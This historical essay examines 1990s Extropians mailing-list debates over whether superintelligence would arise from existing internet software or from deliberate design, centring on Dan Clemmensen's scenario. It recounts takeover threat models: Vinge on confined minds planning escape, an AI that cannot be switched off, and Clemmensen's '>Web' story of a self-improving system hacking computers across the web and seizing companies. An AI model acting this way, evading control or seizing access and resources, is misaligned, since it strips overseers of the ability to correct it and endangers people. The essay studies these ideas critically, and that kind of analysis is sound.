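# Superintelligence from existing internet software or from deliberate design: the debate among 1990s transhumanists

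## The people, the mailing list and the ideas they started from

During the 1990s, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list argued about how the first superintelligence would arise. The list was an email forum for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans beyond their present limits. A superintelligence (the subscribers usually wrote "SI") is an intellect far more capable than the best human minds. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer, held to the existing-resources scenario, in which one programmer could trigger superintelligence by connecting software, data and computers that already existed, with no new theory of how minds work. Others preferred the engineered scenario, in which superintelligence comes from a system that people deliberately built to be intelligent. Anders Sandberg, a student in Sweden, expected a gradual succession of better and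 better minds.

The disagreement mattered in practice because nobody else would get any warning if one person could start the process with ordinary software, whereas people would have time to find out what they were building if it took many groups many years.

### The Extropians list

Max More was president of the Extropy Institute in California, the organisation behind the list. In *Re: Nextropians* (1999), he wrote that the list began "in 1991 or 1992". Perry Metzger started it and, according to More's *Re: History/archive of list* (1996), very soon turned it over to others.

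New subscribers received an information file, which the list's manager reposted in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (McFadzean, 1996). Its topics included life extension, cryonics, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and libertarian politics. According to the file, the list was no place "for debating the basics". Anyone who defended dying a natural death at sixty could expect the others to refute him and then ignore him. Subscribers arguing about superintelligence could therefore assume that their readers had read Eric Drexler on molecular machines and Hans Moravec on robots, since both were on the reading list.

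They also shared a creed, at least loosely. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists five values, including "spontaneous order", meaning order that develops without a central planner, as in a free market. Sympathy for unplanned order did not always lead them to favour an unplanned superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for deliberate design, though in 1999 he signed his emails with the words "Voting for Libertarians".

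The early list was busy and quarrelsome. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, recalled that for most of 1993 it carried more daily mail than Cypherpunks, the cryptography list on which he was writing. The managers tried rating posters and even setting quotas, measures May thought were worse than the noise. He wrote that he and Metzger had both left by early 1994, and that he had heard traffic was below one message a day by January 1996. Morrow (1999), who had stayed on the list, confirmed the quarrels in *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?*, a warning against nostalgia, and added that the list had expelled at least one subscriber.

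In July 1996 the list moved to a new server with a public archive, and most of the debate that can still be read dates from after that move. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post, reports about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. A successor list, extropy-chat, followed.

### Seven of the people who wrote on it

- Dan Clemmensen worked on data communications equipment. Clemmensen (2001), in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, gave his job as systems architect and recalled his 1996 prediction that the singularity would come no later than 2006. He still believed it, though he had also told another subscriber to disregard any prediction more than a year ahead.
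- Anders Sandberg was the main early voice for gradual arrival. He expected machines below human level first, then human-level ones, and only then anything higher.
- Robin Hanson posted *Re: Darwinian Extropy* (1996) from an address at the California Institute of Technology and *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) from one at Berkeley. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) described his plan for an "ideas futures market", in which people would bet on disputed questions, and his writing on uploads, human minds copied into computers.
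- Nick Bostrom, a doctoral student of philosophy in London, posted a definition of superintelligence to the list in 1998.
- Max More took his doctorate in philosophy in 1995. Besides heading the institute he edited its magazine, *Extropy*.
- Eric Watt Forste took part as a subscriber. His is the only one of these seven names missing from the 34 invitees whom Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, listed for a debate he organised in 1998.
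- Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager. In a message that Clemmensen (1997), in *Re: Singularity: Generation gap*, quoted, he called himself an 18-year-old and said that he had met his first computer, a Mac Plus, at seven.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Both scenarios rest on an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Nearly everyone on the list could have read it in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes it at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people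 need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's argument doesn't require a machine as capable as the one he defined. A machine that beat people only at designing machines would be enough to start the loop, even if it were hopeless at poetry or diplomacy. Good also left open where the first machine would come from and how much each improvement would help with the next. If every step is harder than the one before, the "explosion" may be slow. Clemmensen and his critics mostly accepted the loop and argued about those two questions.

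Good had been working towards the idea since at least 1951, when he suggested that a machine would probably become superior to a human once it could do its own programming. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, quotes a 1959 passage in which Good already wrote of an "explosion" and advised that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 Good was explaining that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

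### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction and worked in the department of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University, the affiliation he gave on his own copy of the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He presented it in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. His claim was that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he listed four ways it might happen:

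1. People develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as superhuman entities.
3. Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biology provides ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge based his dates on that trend and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that this forecast was uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which would mean that the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude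 less powerful than the brain. Vinge granted that if the minority was right, there might never be a singularity.

Vinge argued that once such an intellect exists, it will drive progress itself, including the creation of still more intelligent entities in less time. Humans, he noted, solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run trials in their heads rather than in the world. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. He did not think such minds could be forbidden, because each advance in automation brings too great a competitive advantage for everyone to forgo it. He also rejected confinement, since a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to plan an escape, and argued that rules strict enough to hold it would leave it less able than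 unrestrained rivals.

The second half of Vinge's essay matters most for Clemmensen. Vinge wrote that people who talk of superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project, but that networks and interfaces could also produce it. He called this intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising a person's effective intelligence with tools instead of building a separate mind. He thought it was very likely easier than AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. His proposed projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and decision-support systems (software that informs people's choices) in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He said the internet was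 progressing fastest of the items on his list.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would turn out to be clearly safer, but he could not convince himself that it was. He wrote that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" and would keep the rivalry that humans had evolved over millions of years. He thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder.

### What the words meant on the list

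Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ: superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and wisdom. He left open how it would be built, so an AI, a network of computers or a brain with added circuitry could all qualify. Clemmensen's definition was less demanding. His April 1996 paper *Paths to the Singularity*, which Broderick (2002) recirculated in a post of the same title, equated intelligence with "technical creativity" and required only that the first superintelligence be modestly better at it than the cleverest human. His example in Clemmensen (1996), *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, was an experimenter together with a workstation and some software. So when he called a superintelligence easy to start and someone else called it distant, they often meant different things.

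The term "singularity" caused open confusion. The sense that fits most of the debate is the point at which greater than human intelligence makes technical progress too fast for people to foresee or follow. *Re: Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1997) replies to a subscriber who remembered nothing in Vinge about all humanity merging into a hive mind. By July 1998 another subscriber, Bryan Moss, had collected several rival meanings. The first on his list, quoted in *Re: The Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1998), was the date at which population growth appears to become infinite. In a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge himself reduced the idea to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand than any before it.

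In bootstrapping, a system repeatedly uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. This is Good's loop, and Clemmensen gave a reason for expecting it in computers. Clemmensen wrote in September 1996 that nobody understands the basics of human cognition, so attempts to improve our own minds have no firm basis. But people understand machine computation well enough to design better hardware and software. An SI that included a computer could do the same, and so improve that part of itself in "a rapid feedback process". The human partner would supply the abilities that computers lack at the start.

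### Computing in 1996

The web was about five years old and most people had yet to use it. The list's information file included instructions for getting More's essays by email for readers without a browser. Clemmensen observed in 1997 that Vinge's work came before the web, although the web did exist in March 1993, when few people had heard of it. Clemmensen was struck more by the machines behind the web than by its pages. Hanson (1996), in *Re: What is Intelligence?*, quoted an exchange in which Clemmensen said that the computing power available to a single researcher or hacker had lately grown much faster than before, because computers were joining the internet.

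AltaVista, a search engine that the Digital Equipment Corporation had opened in December 1995, let anyone search the full text of a large part of the web. Clemmensen, who admitted that he did not know much about decision support, used it to research the subject for his paper and found a great deal of activity in university departments. Linux was an operating system that volunteers across the internet had been writing since 1991. Its source code, the text that programmers write, was open to everyone, so a person (or in principle a program) could read it, change it and run the result. Cyc was the most ambitious knowledge base of the time, a store of facts and rules in a form that programs can use. Douglas Lenat had begun it in 1984, and his staff were entering common sense by hand.

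Artificial intelligence had a poor reputation. Companies had spent heavily in the 1980s on expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to specialist problems, and many had given up on them by the end of the decade. Clemmensen called the traditional research "disappointing", and wrote that "to an outsider" AI seemed almost entirely academic, with major gaps still to fill. He accepted that newer methods, including neural networks, could lead to superintelligence. This was one engineer's impression from outside the field, but it explains much of his preference for a route that needed no breakthrough in AI.

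### What survives of the posts

The posts survive in several damaged web copies, because some software dropped the ends of long lines. Clemmensen's reply to Sandberg of September 10, 1996 is missing the subject of a sentence that explains why an experiment aimed at producing an SI should lead to rapid gains in intelligence. The text has "the", a line break, and then "is likely to result in rapid intelligence gain". Several nouns with different meanings would fit, so any choice would be a guess. Sometimes a second copy has the missing text. Vinge's message of September 1998 lacks the word "different" in one copy of Hanson's post but has it in another.

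The list's first five years are a larger gap. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996) told a subscriber that no public archive covered them. When Yudkowsky learned of this, he compared it to the burning of the Library of Alexandria in *Re: Nextropians* (1999). More replied that he had kept practically everything himself. In 1996 he had written that his collection was mostly on floppy disks. Someone may therefore have made Clemmensen's or Sandberg's argument on the list before 1996, so claims about who thought of either first are unreliable.

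The surviving posts may not all have been meant for outsiders. In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares some of the list's former members, that subscribers had agreed to keep discussions from before 1998 private. Wei Dai, a former subscriber who had just put up a mirror of the archive, noticed that it included posts from 1996 and 1997 and asked about the discrepancy. Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

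Posts from 1996 confirm this. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that readers of the former list always needed the writer's permission to forward a message. More replied the next day, "The list has always been private, but now it's not." By October, subscribers could read in the information file that they should expect their messages to be in a publicly accessible archive. The list stopped being private in July 1996, about seven weeks before Clemmensen and Sandberg's exchange that September.

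## Four meanings of "emergence"

Clemmensen expected superintelligence to come out of the internet. So did several of his contemporaries, but they had quite different events in mind, and a reader who heard that a mind might "emerge" from the net could easily take one for another. In the usual sense of the word, a property emerges when parts interact and produce something that none of them has and nobody planned. Drivers who each brake a little too hard produce a traffic jam that no driver wanted. Writers applied this kind of language to at least four ideas about the internet:

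- The waking network: a computer network becomes a mind, unplanned, once it is large enough.
- The global brain: people and the web together come to work as a single intelligence.
- Evolved software: viruses and other programs that copy themselves evolve on the internet until some of them are intelligent.
- The existing-resources scenario: a person joins tools that already exist, and the combination improves itself.

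Many objections to the other three ideas don't touch Clemmensen's existing-resources scenario, and evidence for them doesn't help it.

### The waking network

The image of waking up comes from Vinge's 1993 essay. Besides listing networks among his four routes, Vinge wrote that if networking spread into enough everyday devices, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". Just before this, he imagined researchers who adjust a few parameters in a program and find, to their surprise, that it is no longer "catatonic". If such a program spread from the laboratory into every connected device, people outside would see a general awakening. The word "seem" therefore describes how the event might look, and the remark could come true without a network becoming a mind by growing. Vinge also described a future in which nothing ever woke up, because nobody could automate hardware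 design and hardware stopped improving after becoming very powerful.

In *Excerpts from The Spike*, from his book on the singularity, the Australian writer Damien Broderick (2001) wrote that the world telephone network will never "wake up" on reaching some critical density, even with billions of switches. He reasoned that more cable channels, or more cells in the mobile phone system, are "merely additive" and give people more of what a network already does. He wrote that artificial intelligence programs on very fast machines might wake up.

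A network could develop a mind by growing only if minds came from the number and density of connections, whatever those connections carried. Brains have a great many connections, but evolution and learning have shaped which neurons connect and how strongly. Engineers shape a telephone network to deliver calls, and it gets better at that. *The Future of Self*, published in The Independent in October 1996, has a similar gap in its argument. It rated a single neural network no higher than a flatworm for brain power but suggested that linking them all would potentially give the sum of all knowledge. Holding all that knowledge would not be enough for thinking, because a library with every book could hold it without thinking.

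Hanson pointed out that computers had been joining the internet for years without any conspicuous takeoff. He was answering Clemmensen, whose suggestion he regarded as "wishful thinking", according to Broderick. His objection is stronger against the idea that a network could wake up through connection alone than against Clemmensen's suggestion. Even so, a believer can reply that the network has not yet reached the critical size, and Broderick himself allowed that it might do so "perhaps tomorrow". Because that reply can be made at any size, no observation could count against the idea unless someone says what the threshold is and why.

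In the scenario where a network wakes up, people lay the cables and send the messages, but none of them intends to create a mind or has any say in what that mind wants.

### The global brain

Wikipedia's *Global brain* (2025) defines the global brain as a vision of the worldwide communications network that connects all humans and their technology. In this vision, as the network stores more information and takes over work that organisations used to coordinate, it increasingly acts as the planet's brain. People are parts of that brain and do much of its thinking.

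Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), was a leading advocate in the 1990s. He and Johan Bollen proposed web links that would grow stronger when readers followed them, much as connections between neurons strengthen with use. The web would then learn from its readers without any of them trying to teach it. Marc Stiegler, a science fiction writer who also worked in software, had connected hypermedia (documents that link to one another) with the singularity in a 1980s magazine article.

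Vinge's route through networks belongs mostly here, because he wrote of networks "and their associated users". Elsewhere in the essay, he compared the internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of all life on Earth as a data processor. He thought the internet was repeating this a million times faster, with "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)". He also suggested that designers of groupware, software for teams, should regard a group at work as a "combination organism".

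A weak version of the claim is true. No single person could have made a 1996 workstation from raw materials, but people working together made millions. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to do far more. Connecting people helps most with problems they can divide among themselves, and less with problems that one person has to keep in mind as a whole, such as a difficult proof. Faster links don't obviously change that.

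The goals of a global brain would come from its users, but no user would choose them. David Brin, another science fiction writer, disliked the common version in which one great being absorbs everybody and thinks one thought at a time. In his novel *Earth*, people remain individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness. Broderick quotes Vinge as saying that even the egalitarian version, "an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind", could look like a nightmare.

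In an essay for a 1996 science fiction convention, Vinge imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes. Parts of it would merge to work on a difficult problem and later split into smaller selves, perhaps only human in size. This resembles a global brain, but many of the nodes are already superhuman when they join. The essay describes how superintelligences might live together but leaves open where the first ones came from.

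The picture of the internet as a living thing also had a political use. Terranova (1996), a thesis on internet culture that covers the Extropians, examines how online communities responded to the first American laws aimed at regulating the internet. It criticises the idea that communication by computer is inherently self-regulating and democratic, and connects that idea with popular talk of the internet as a self-regulating organism. Someone could accept that picture because they disliked regulation, without having any view on whether networks can think.

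### Evolved software

Natural selection requires things that copy themselves with variations that affect which copies last. Computer viruses already copied themselves, so some writers in the 1990s expected variation and selection to follow. In a 1995 Wired article, Julian Dibbell quoted Chris Langton, an artificial life researcher who expected the world's digital systems to become complex enough to support "a staggering diversity of autonomously evolving programs". Elon University keeps the quote in its collection of early predictions about the internet.

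Dibbell explained how such programs might move between computers. An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a particular language, whatever machine it is on. If nearly every computer had an interpreter for the same language, Dibbell argued in a passage also kept at Elon University, the net would become almost a single supercomputer, and each wandering "digital organism" would be one process running on it. He named Tierra, a system in which the biologist Tom Ray had let small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processor time, as one way to do this. Parasites evolved in Tierra, but Ray had written the ancestral program by hand, and it could already copy itself.

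Neither man was predicting superintelligence in these passages. In another extract at Elon University, Dibbell presents self-replicating programs as a useful way to coordinate communication and computing on a chaotic network. George Dyson, a historian of technology, went further in *Darwin Among the Machines*. According to Salon (1997), he suggested that a new kind of intelligence might emerge "undirected and unplanned" from the complexity of a connected world, with fragments of software replicating across the internet. This combines the idea of evolved software with that of the waking network. The two need separate arguments because evolution is a mechanism by which programs could become more complex, while the growth of the network only gives them more room.

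The transhumanist most closely associated with this idea is James Hughes, whom Tricycle's *Cyborg Buddha* describes as a bioethicist, sociologist and former Buddhist monk. The attribution is second-hand and comes from an anonymous comment under the blog post *The Superlative Summary* (2007). The commenter wrote that Hughes had spoken and written about computer viruses evolving on the internet and expected advanced AI to arise that way, but did not quote him or name a text. The commenter thought this route "tremendously less plausible" than building an AI on purpose. The comment also dates from well after the 1990s, so it isn't evidence that Hughes argued for this on the Extropians list.

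There are good reasons for that judgement. The programs would have to survive on machines whose owners delete viruses when they find them. Intelligence would also have to help a program spread, and a small program that copies quickly and hides well may do better than a clever one. Bacteria show that selection can run for a very long time, and solve hard problems, without making individual organisms intelligent. Vinge brought them up for another purpose, as a gentler model of competition. He admired how freely they exchange genes and how they evolve around antibiotics, and he called their whole kingdom a vast search engine with some 4,000 million years of solutions in it. But he also thought that bacteria had limits they were unlikely ever to pass.

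Whether evolved AI counts as designed depends on whether people do the selecting. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a contribution to a more recent debate about evolving AI, discusses other researchers' distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. Boudry and his co-author Friederich had drawn a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Only an ecosystem scenario would produce intelligence that nobody was aiming for. A programmer who generates a thousand variants and keeps the best ten is a breeder, and the result is designed even if the programmer can't explain how it works. The anonymous commenter likewise counted evolutionary algorithms among the ways of building AI intentionally, and Clemmensen listed genetic algorithms under AI research.

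In other predictions, people would build an intelligence first, and it would start to evolve afterwards. Robert Epstein, the founder of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, told Wired in 1995 that a true AI would want to replicate and protect itself. According to an extract at Elon University, he said its copies would mutate and spread through the net, and nobody would be able to turn them off.

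### A person who joins existing tools

Clemmensen's wording helps explain why people confused his scenario with a network waking up. Broderick discusses it under the heading "The Internet wakes up", and quotes Clemmensen's suggestion that the internet might enter "a super-critical condition in which a single seed may precipitate a phase change". Broderick compares this to very cold water that suddenly turns to ice. But Clemmensen's seed is a piece of software, such as a decision-support package or a knowledge base, and somebody has to run it. The network only provides computing power and data. In his best-known version, a student connects a few programs and uses the combined system to improve itself.

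In the paper that Broderick recirculated, people would set the goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, calculate and present the results. This needed no new theory of minds, but he said that human programmers would first have to improve existing programs for decision support, software development and video presentation, and he called the interface software "the hard part". The claim about "existing resources" is therefore more that programmers already knew enough to write the missing software than that the software already existed.

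In this scenario, the use of the materials is emergent. The volunteers who wrote Linux, the staff who typed facts into Cyc, and the owners of the computers on the internet were not making parts for one mind. The person who joins the parts does have a purpose, but how ambitious it is differs between Clemmensen's texts. The student in the story that Broderick quotes begins by trying to improve a decision-support system, and nothing suggests that he set out to create a superintelligence. In the 1996 paper, Clemmensen wanted people to compare the possible routes, estimate the time and effort for each, and then start work on the best. In both versions, somebody deliberately applies a system to itself, which distinguishes them from the other three ideas.

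Broderick doubted that the student's creation was a new kind of mind. To him it looked like "a perfectly ordinary person with a powerful tool". Clemmensen's answer depended on his narrow definition of intelligence, which here covered only the design and implementation of better computer hardware and software. The combination of student and tool would still qualify under that definition, though the student might be no wiser than before and no better at English.

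Clemmensen's idea appears to be the only one of the four that a subscriber argued in detail in the list's surviving posts. He specified which kinds of software needed work and how long each stage would take, and other subscribers answered him. Vinge wrote only a few sentences about the waking network, Brin put his planetary consciousness in a novel, and the predictions about digital organisms appeared in Wired.

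### Comparison with a designed system

Yudkowsky's proposal for a seed AI, intended to understand and rewrite its own code, is the designed system that matters most in this debate.

| | Did anyone aim at intelligence? | Does it need new theory? | Who sets the goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking network | No | Nobody needs one to build it, but a forecast needs one | Nobody |
| Global brain | Mostly no, though Heylighen wanted to improve how the web learned | Perhaps, to make the whole better than its members | The users between them, with no single user in charge |
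| Evolved software | No, unless people select the programs | No, if selection favours intelligence | Selection, which favours whatever spreads |
| Existing-resources scenario | Someone aimed at a better tool, or at superintelligence itself | No, according to Clemmensen | The human partner, at least at first |
| Designed system | Yes | Usually, since the designers must know what to build | The designers, at least at first |

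A mind can appear by accident without anyone having a theory of minds, as human minds did through natural selection. But anyone who predicts such an accident needs a reason to expect it. Lacking a theory delays a designer's project, but it leaves a forecast with no grounds for its date, or even for thinking that a mind will appear. Clemmensen tried to avoid both problems by including a human in the system, who already had the abilities that nobody knew how to program.

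The qualifier "at least at first" also matters, because a system's goals could change. Clemmensen thought that the first human collaborators would profoundly affect >Web, his name for the initial combination of people and computers, and he worried about collaborators with a racist or fundamentalist agenda. But he expected >Web to "outgrow" whatever ideas they gave it. The designers of a seed AI would face a related question about what goals their system would have after rewriting itself. In both cases, unlike with a waking network or an escaped virus, there is somebody to ask about the goals before the process starts.

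The ideas also face different practical objections. Broderick records that some critics told Clemmensen that firewalls protected the internet's separate systems from invasion. Firewalls are a real obstacle for a virus and for the student, who has to break into other people's machines, but they hardly affect a global brain, whose members take part willingly.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a company's search engine can change its own code. It tries small changes, measures whether results come back faster, and keeps the changes that help. Its engineers want better searches and aren't trying to build a mind. If an engineer examines each change and decides what to improve next, this is close to the existing-resources scenario. If the program runs by itself against a measure the engineers fixed in advance, the engineers act as breeders, and the system is designed, but for something other than building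 a mind. If the clicks of millions of users decide which version survives, the system partly resembles the global brain. It would become evolved software in the ecosystem sense only if versions began copying themselves to machines where nobody was choosing among them.

None of this makes the search engine a case of bootstrapping, because finding web pages faster doesn't make a program better at finding improvements to its own code. Bootstrapping requires a system to improve the same ability it uses to make improvements, which is why Clemmensen's student starts with a system that helps people develop software. A search engine might qualify indirectly if its programmers used it to find better algorithms, but much of the process would then depend on the programmers.

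A company whose staff and software together outperform any one member is harder to classify. People founded it on purpose and chose its tools, as in the existing-resources scenario, but its abilities come from many people cooperating, as in the global brain. It is also unclear who sets its goals. A contributor to Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, argues that organisations have "a life of their own" and that their founders, shareholders, employees and customers do not control them. The argument uses Ashby's law of requisite variety, the cybernetic principle that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. The law may rule out complete control by one person, but a board can still close a division or stop a project, so people can still set some of a company's goals.

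Vinge offered a way to see such a thing as superhuman. In 1998 he suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman creature might be no deeper than a human mind, while the organisation under it gathered and compared far more information than any human could. A managing director with a good company fits that description, as does Clemmensen's student at the keyboard.

This is a problem for Clemmensen's definition. A chip manufacturer designs better hardware than any individual can, and it uses computers containing its existing chips to design the next ones. By his narrow standard, it was already a self-improving superintelligence in 1996, yet there had been no singularity. Designing computers better than any one person can is therefore not enough, and the improvements must also come quickly. A manufacturer needs years to design a chip and build the factory for it. Clemmensen expected the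 first improvements to be in software alone, which >Web could rewrite and run at once on existing machines.

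## Clemmensen's scenario of one programmer, existing software and the internet

Clemmensen described his scenario in *Paths to the Singularity*, a paper he thought he had lost until Broderick reposted it in 2002. The surviving version is dated 20 April 1996. In it, one or more people and a computer system together form the first superintelligence, >Web, and Clemmensen gives times for the early stages of its growth. In his posts to the Extropians list over the next two years, he gave more detail on points the paper left vague, including who might start the process and what that person might be doing at the time.

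The paper requires the first superintelligence to be based on technology and to be modestly better at technical invention than the cleverest human. A brilliant engineer can't rewrite her own brain, and a 1996 computer, though easy to reprogram, couldn't work out what to change. An entity that was both inventive and easy to modify could improve itself. In a September 1996 post, Clemmensen granted that other kinds of intellectual activity were valuable, but he left them out because they played no part in this self-improvement.

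In the same post, he based the feedback on three assumptions. He assumed that speed and knowledge are important components of intelligence, that computers with new software can give existing people more of both, and that a more intelligent researcher can understand intelligence better and so find further ways to increase it. Search engines and faster workstations already gave some support to the first two. The third is the most important, because without it people would get one improvement and then stop.

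### The human, the computer and the joystick

Clemmensen called his division of labour between human and computer practical and thought it needed no deep theory. The difficulty was getting information across quickly enough in both directions.

The human would receive information as a moving picture, since human vision already takes in a great deal at once. Clemmensen's models in *Paths to the Singularity* were the computer games Fury 3, a flight game, and Doom, in which the player runs through a labyrinth. He wrote that both games present information as fast as the player can absorb it. The software for >Web would have to do this for abstract problems. Few people can picture a space of many dimensions, so the program would reduce each problem to three dimensions of space and one of time, and show whatever didn't fit through colour, brightness, texture and familiar objects such as aeroplanes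 or animals.

In the other direction, a joystick and a microphone would be enough, because the human's job was to make decisions, and a decision contains very little data. Clemmensen expected displays to shrink to the size of spectacles, but he didn't think anyone had to wait for them. In 2002 he recalled believing in 1996 that new peripherals were necessary, then changing his mind soon afterwards. He seems to have remembered the change as bigger than it was, since he had already called existing hardware "probably adequate" in the April 1996 version.

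The comparison with games makes the scenario look easier than it is, though. A player chooses among a few moves and sees the result within a second, and the game is easy to draw because it is about objects in space. An operating system has no obvious visual form, and the best change to its design may be one that nobody has thought of. A joystick can only select from what is on the screen. If the computer comes up with the good new designs to display, it is doing the inventive work that Clemmensen wanted the human to do. If the human has to think of them, the work goes no faster than the human can think.

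In an exchange with Sandberg in October 1996, Clemmensen wrote that in his experience innovators spend most of their time waiting for some process to finish before they can make their next decision. Automating those processes would shorten the time between decisions. The gain would depend on the share of time spent waiting. If all the waiting disappeared, a programmer who had spent nine hours out of every ten waiting could work ten times as fast, while one who had spent half the day waiting could work only twice as fast. Hanson objected that people already made decisions at a high rate in war games, financial trading and web surfing, and that none of this had produced fast economic growth.

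### The software that already existed

The internet's operating systems and communications software could serve >Web unchanged, but the programs for decision support, presentation and software development needed more work. The decision-support research Clemmensen found was mostly about helping groups of people reach decisions, and he expected that the computer could play a larger role.

In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen called better development tools the most cost-effective investment for anyone who wanted to bring the singularity closer. They would shorten the wait for >Web and determine how fast it could improve once it existed. He singled out performance monitors, which show which parts of a program a computer uses most. A good monitor would show >Web which parts to improve first. Speeding up a routine that takes half of a program's running time can nearly double the program's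 speed, while perfecting one that takes one per cent gains almost nothing.

On 31 August 1996, Clemmensen advised the list to concentrate on software tools and the visual presentation of information, which he thought was the quickest way to superintelligence. He wrote that this would lead to the singularity within ten years, a figure he called arbitrary in 2002. He added that he wrote "SI" rather than "AI" because his argument didn't depend on exactly what kind of thing the superintelligence was.

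### From a few hours to three weeks

*Paths to the Singularity* divides the growth of >Web into phases. In the first, >Web rewrites its own software until it is making the best possible use of every computer it can reach, probably all the computers on the internet. Clemmensen allowed "a few hours at most" for this. The phase ends because the existing machines have no spare capacity left, and further growth requires new ones.

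At that point >Web lacks control over physical things. In the second phase it buys controlling interests in companies, sends them specifications for automated machine tools, and uses those tools to make more tools. It also orders more computers and adds them to itself. Clemmensen estimated that a human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks to direct all this. He thought >Web might do it in hours, because it could search all the public information on the world's computers. This would show it which companies had the best equipment, which needed business enough to start work immediately, and which would be easy to take over.

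Clemmensen called the next phase impossible to predict and gave only an example. With the machinery from the second phase, >Web might make assemblers, the devices in Drexler's nanotechnology that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He used a different name, S, for whatever existed after that. He suggested that S might decide to turn the Sun into a neutron star because a computer made of such dense matter could run six to nine orders of magnitude faster than one of the same mass made of atoms.

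In a post of 4 September 1996, Clemmensen described the second phase in the first person. If he were part of the first superintelligence, he wrote, he would begin by adding to the computer part of himself. He would use the extra intelligence to get a large amount of money and solve the remaining engineering problems of nanotechnology. Then he would send purchase orders to machine-tool manufacturers and hire people to build the first assemblers. He expected that within weeks he would have more intelligence, sensors and machinery than all of humanity.

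Some of these times are better supported than others. The first phase consists of copying and running programs, which computers do quickly. The second requires people to make and deliver machine tools, and the buyer's intelligence alone doesn't shorten those delays. Clemmensen gave no calculation for his three weeks. He also expected >Web to discover, within an hour of coming into existence, whatever humanity could discover in the next five years. That would make it more than 40,000 times as productive as all the world's researchers before it had finished absorbing the internet. Such productivity would require runaway feedback almost immediately, which Hanson and others disputed.

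### The student at two in the morning

On 9 October 1996, Clemmensen retold the story as one night's work and called it the "SI Dream". Its hero is a researcher, probably a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who is drinking Jolt cola and programming when he should be studying for an English exam.

- At 2 a.m. he is trying to improve a decision-support system by connecting it to a knowledge base and to a program that presents information graphically. The knowledge base is about software development, because he built it the year before for a class in software engineering.
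- He gets the combination working. Since this system is what he happens to be working on, he uses its first trial run to improve the system itself. It succeeds, and he installs the new version.
- With the new version he improves his operating system, which he can do because he uses Linux and has the source code. He improves his hacking program next. Then he takes over the other workstations in the dormitory through the network, improves those too, and rewrites his program to run on many machines at once.
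- At about 4 a.m. he breaks into the rest of the university's computers and starts on the web. He extends the knowledge base, probably by breaking into Cyc.
- His program has spread across the entire web by 6 a.m.
- Before the stock market closes that afternoon, he has bought control of "a nice collection of companies" on the New York Stock Exchange.

The archived copy of the post breaks off before the name of the exchange, which survives because Hanson quoted the sentence in his reply.

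Absorbing the internet takes four hours here, in line with the paper. Buying companies takes much less time than the weeks Clemmensen allowed in September, and he didn't explain where the student got the money.

Clemmensen used the word "optimize" for nearly every step before 4 a.m. Programmers normally use it to mean making a program run faster or in less memory, but a faster copy of a decision-support system only reaches the same conclusions sooner. To outwit the owners of the world's computers and then beat the stock market, the student's system has to start reaching better conclusions at some point, and the story has no step at which this clearly happens. It most likely happens during the first trial run, when the system and the student together find a better design for the system. Clemmensen would have said that the student supplied the insight, but then the student would have to keep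 supplying it while also taking over the internet that same night.

The raid on Cyc adds facts, and Clemmensen counted knowledge as a component of intelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which estimates when computers will match the brain, Bostrom (1998) thought systems with hand-entered knowledge, like Cyc, might be good for certain practical tasks but wouldn't persuade sceptics that superintelligence was near.

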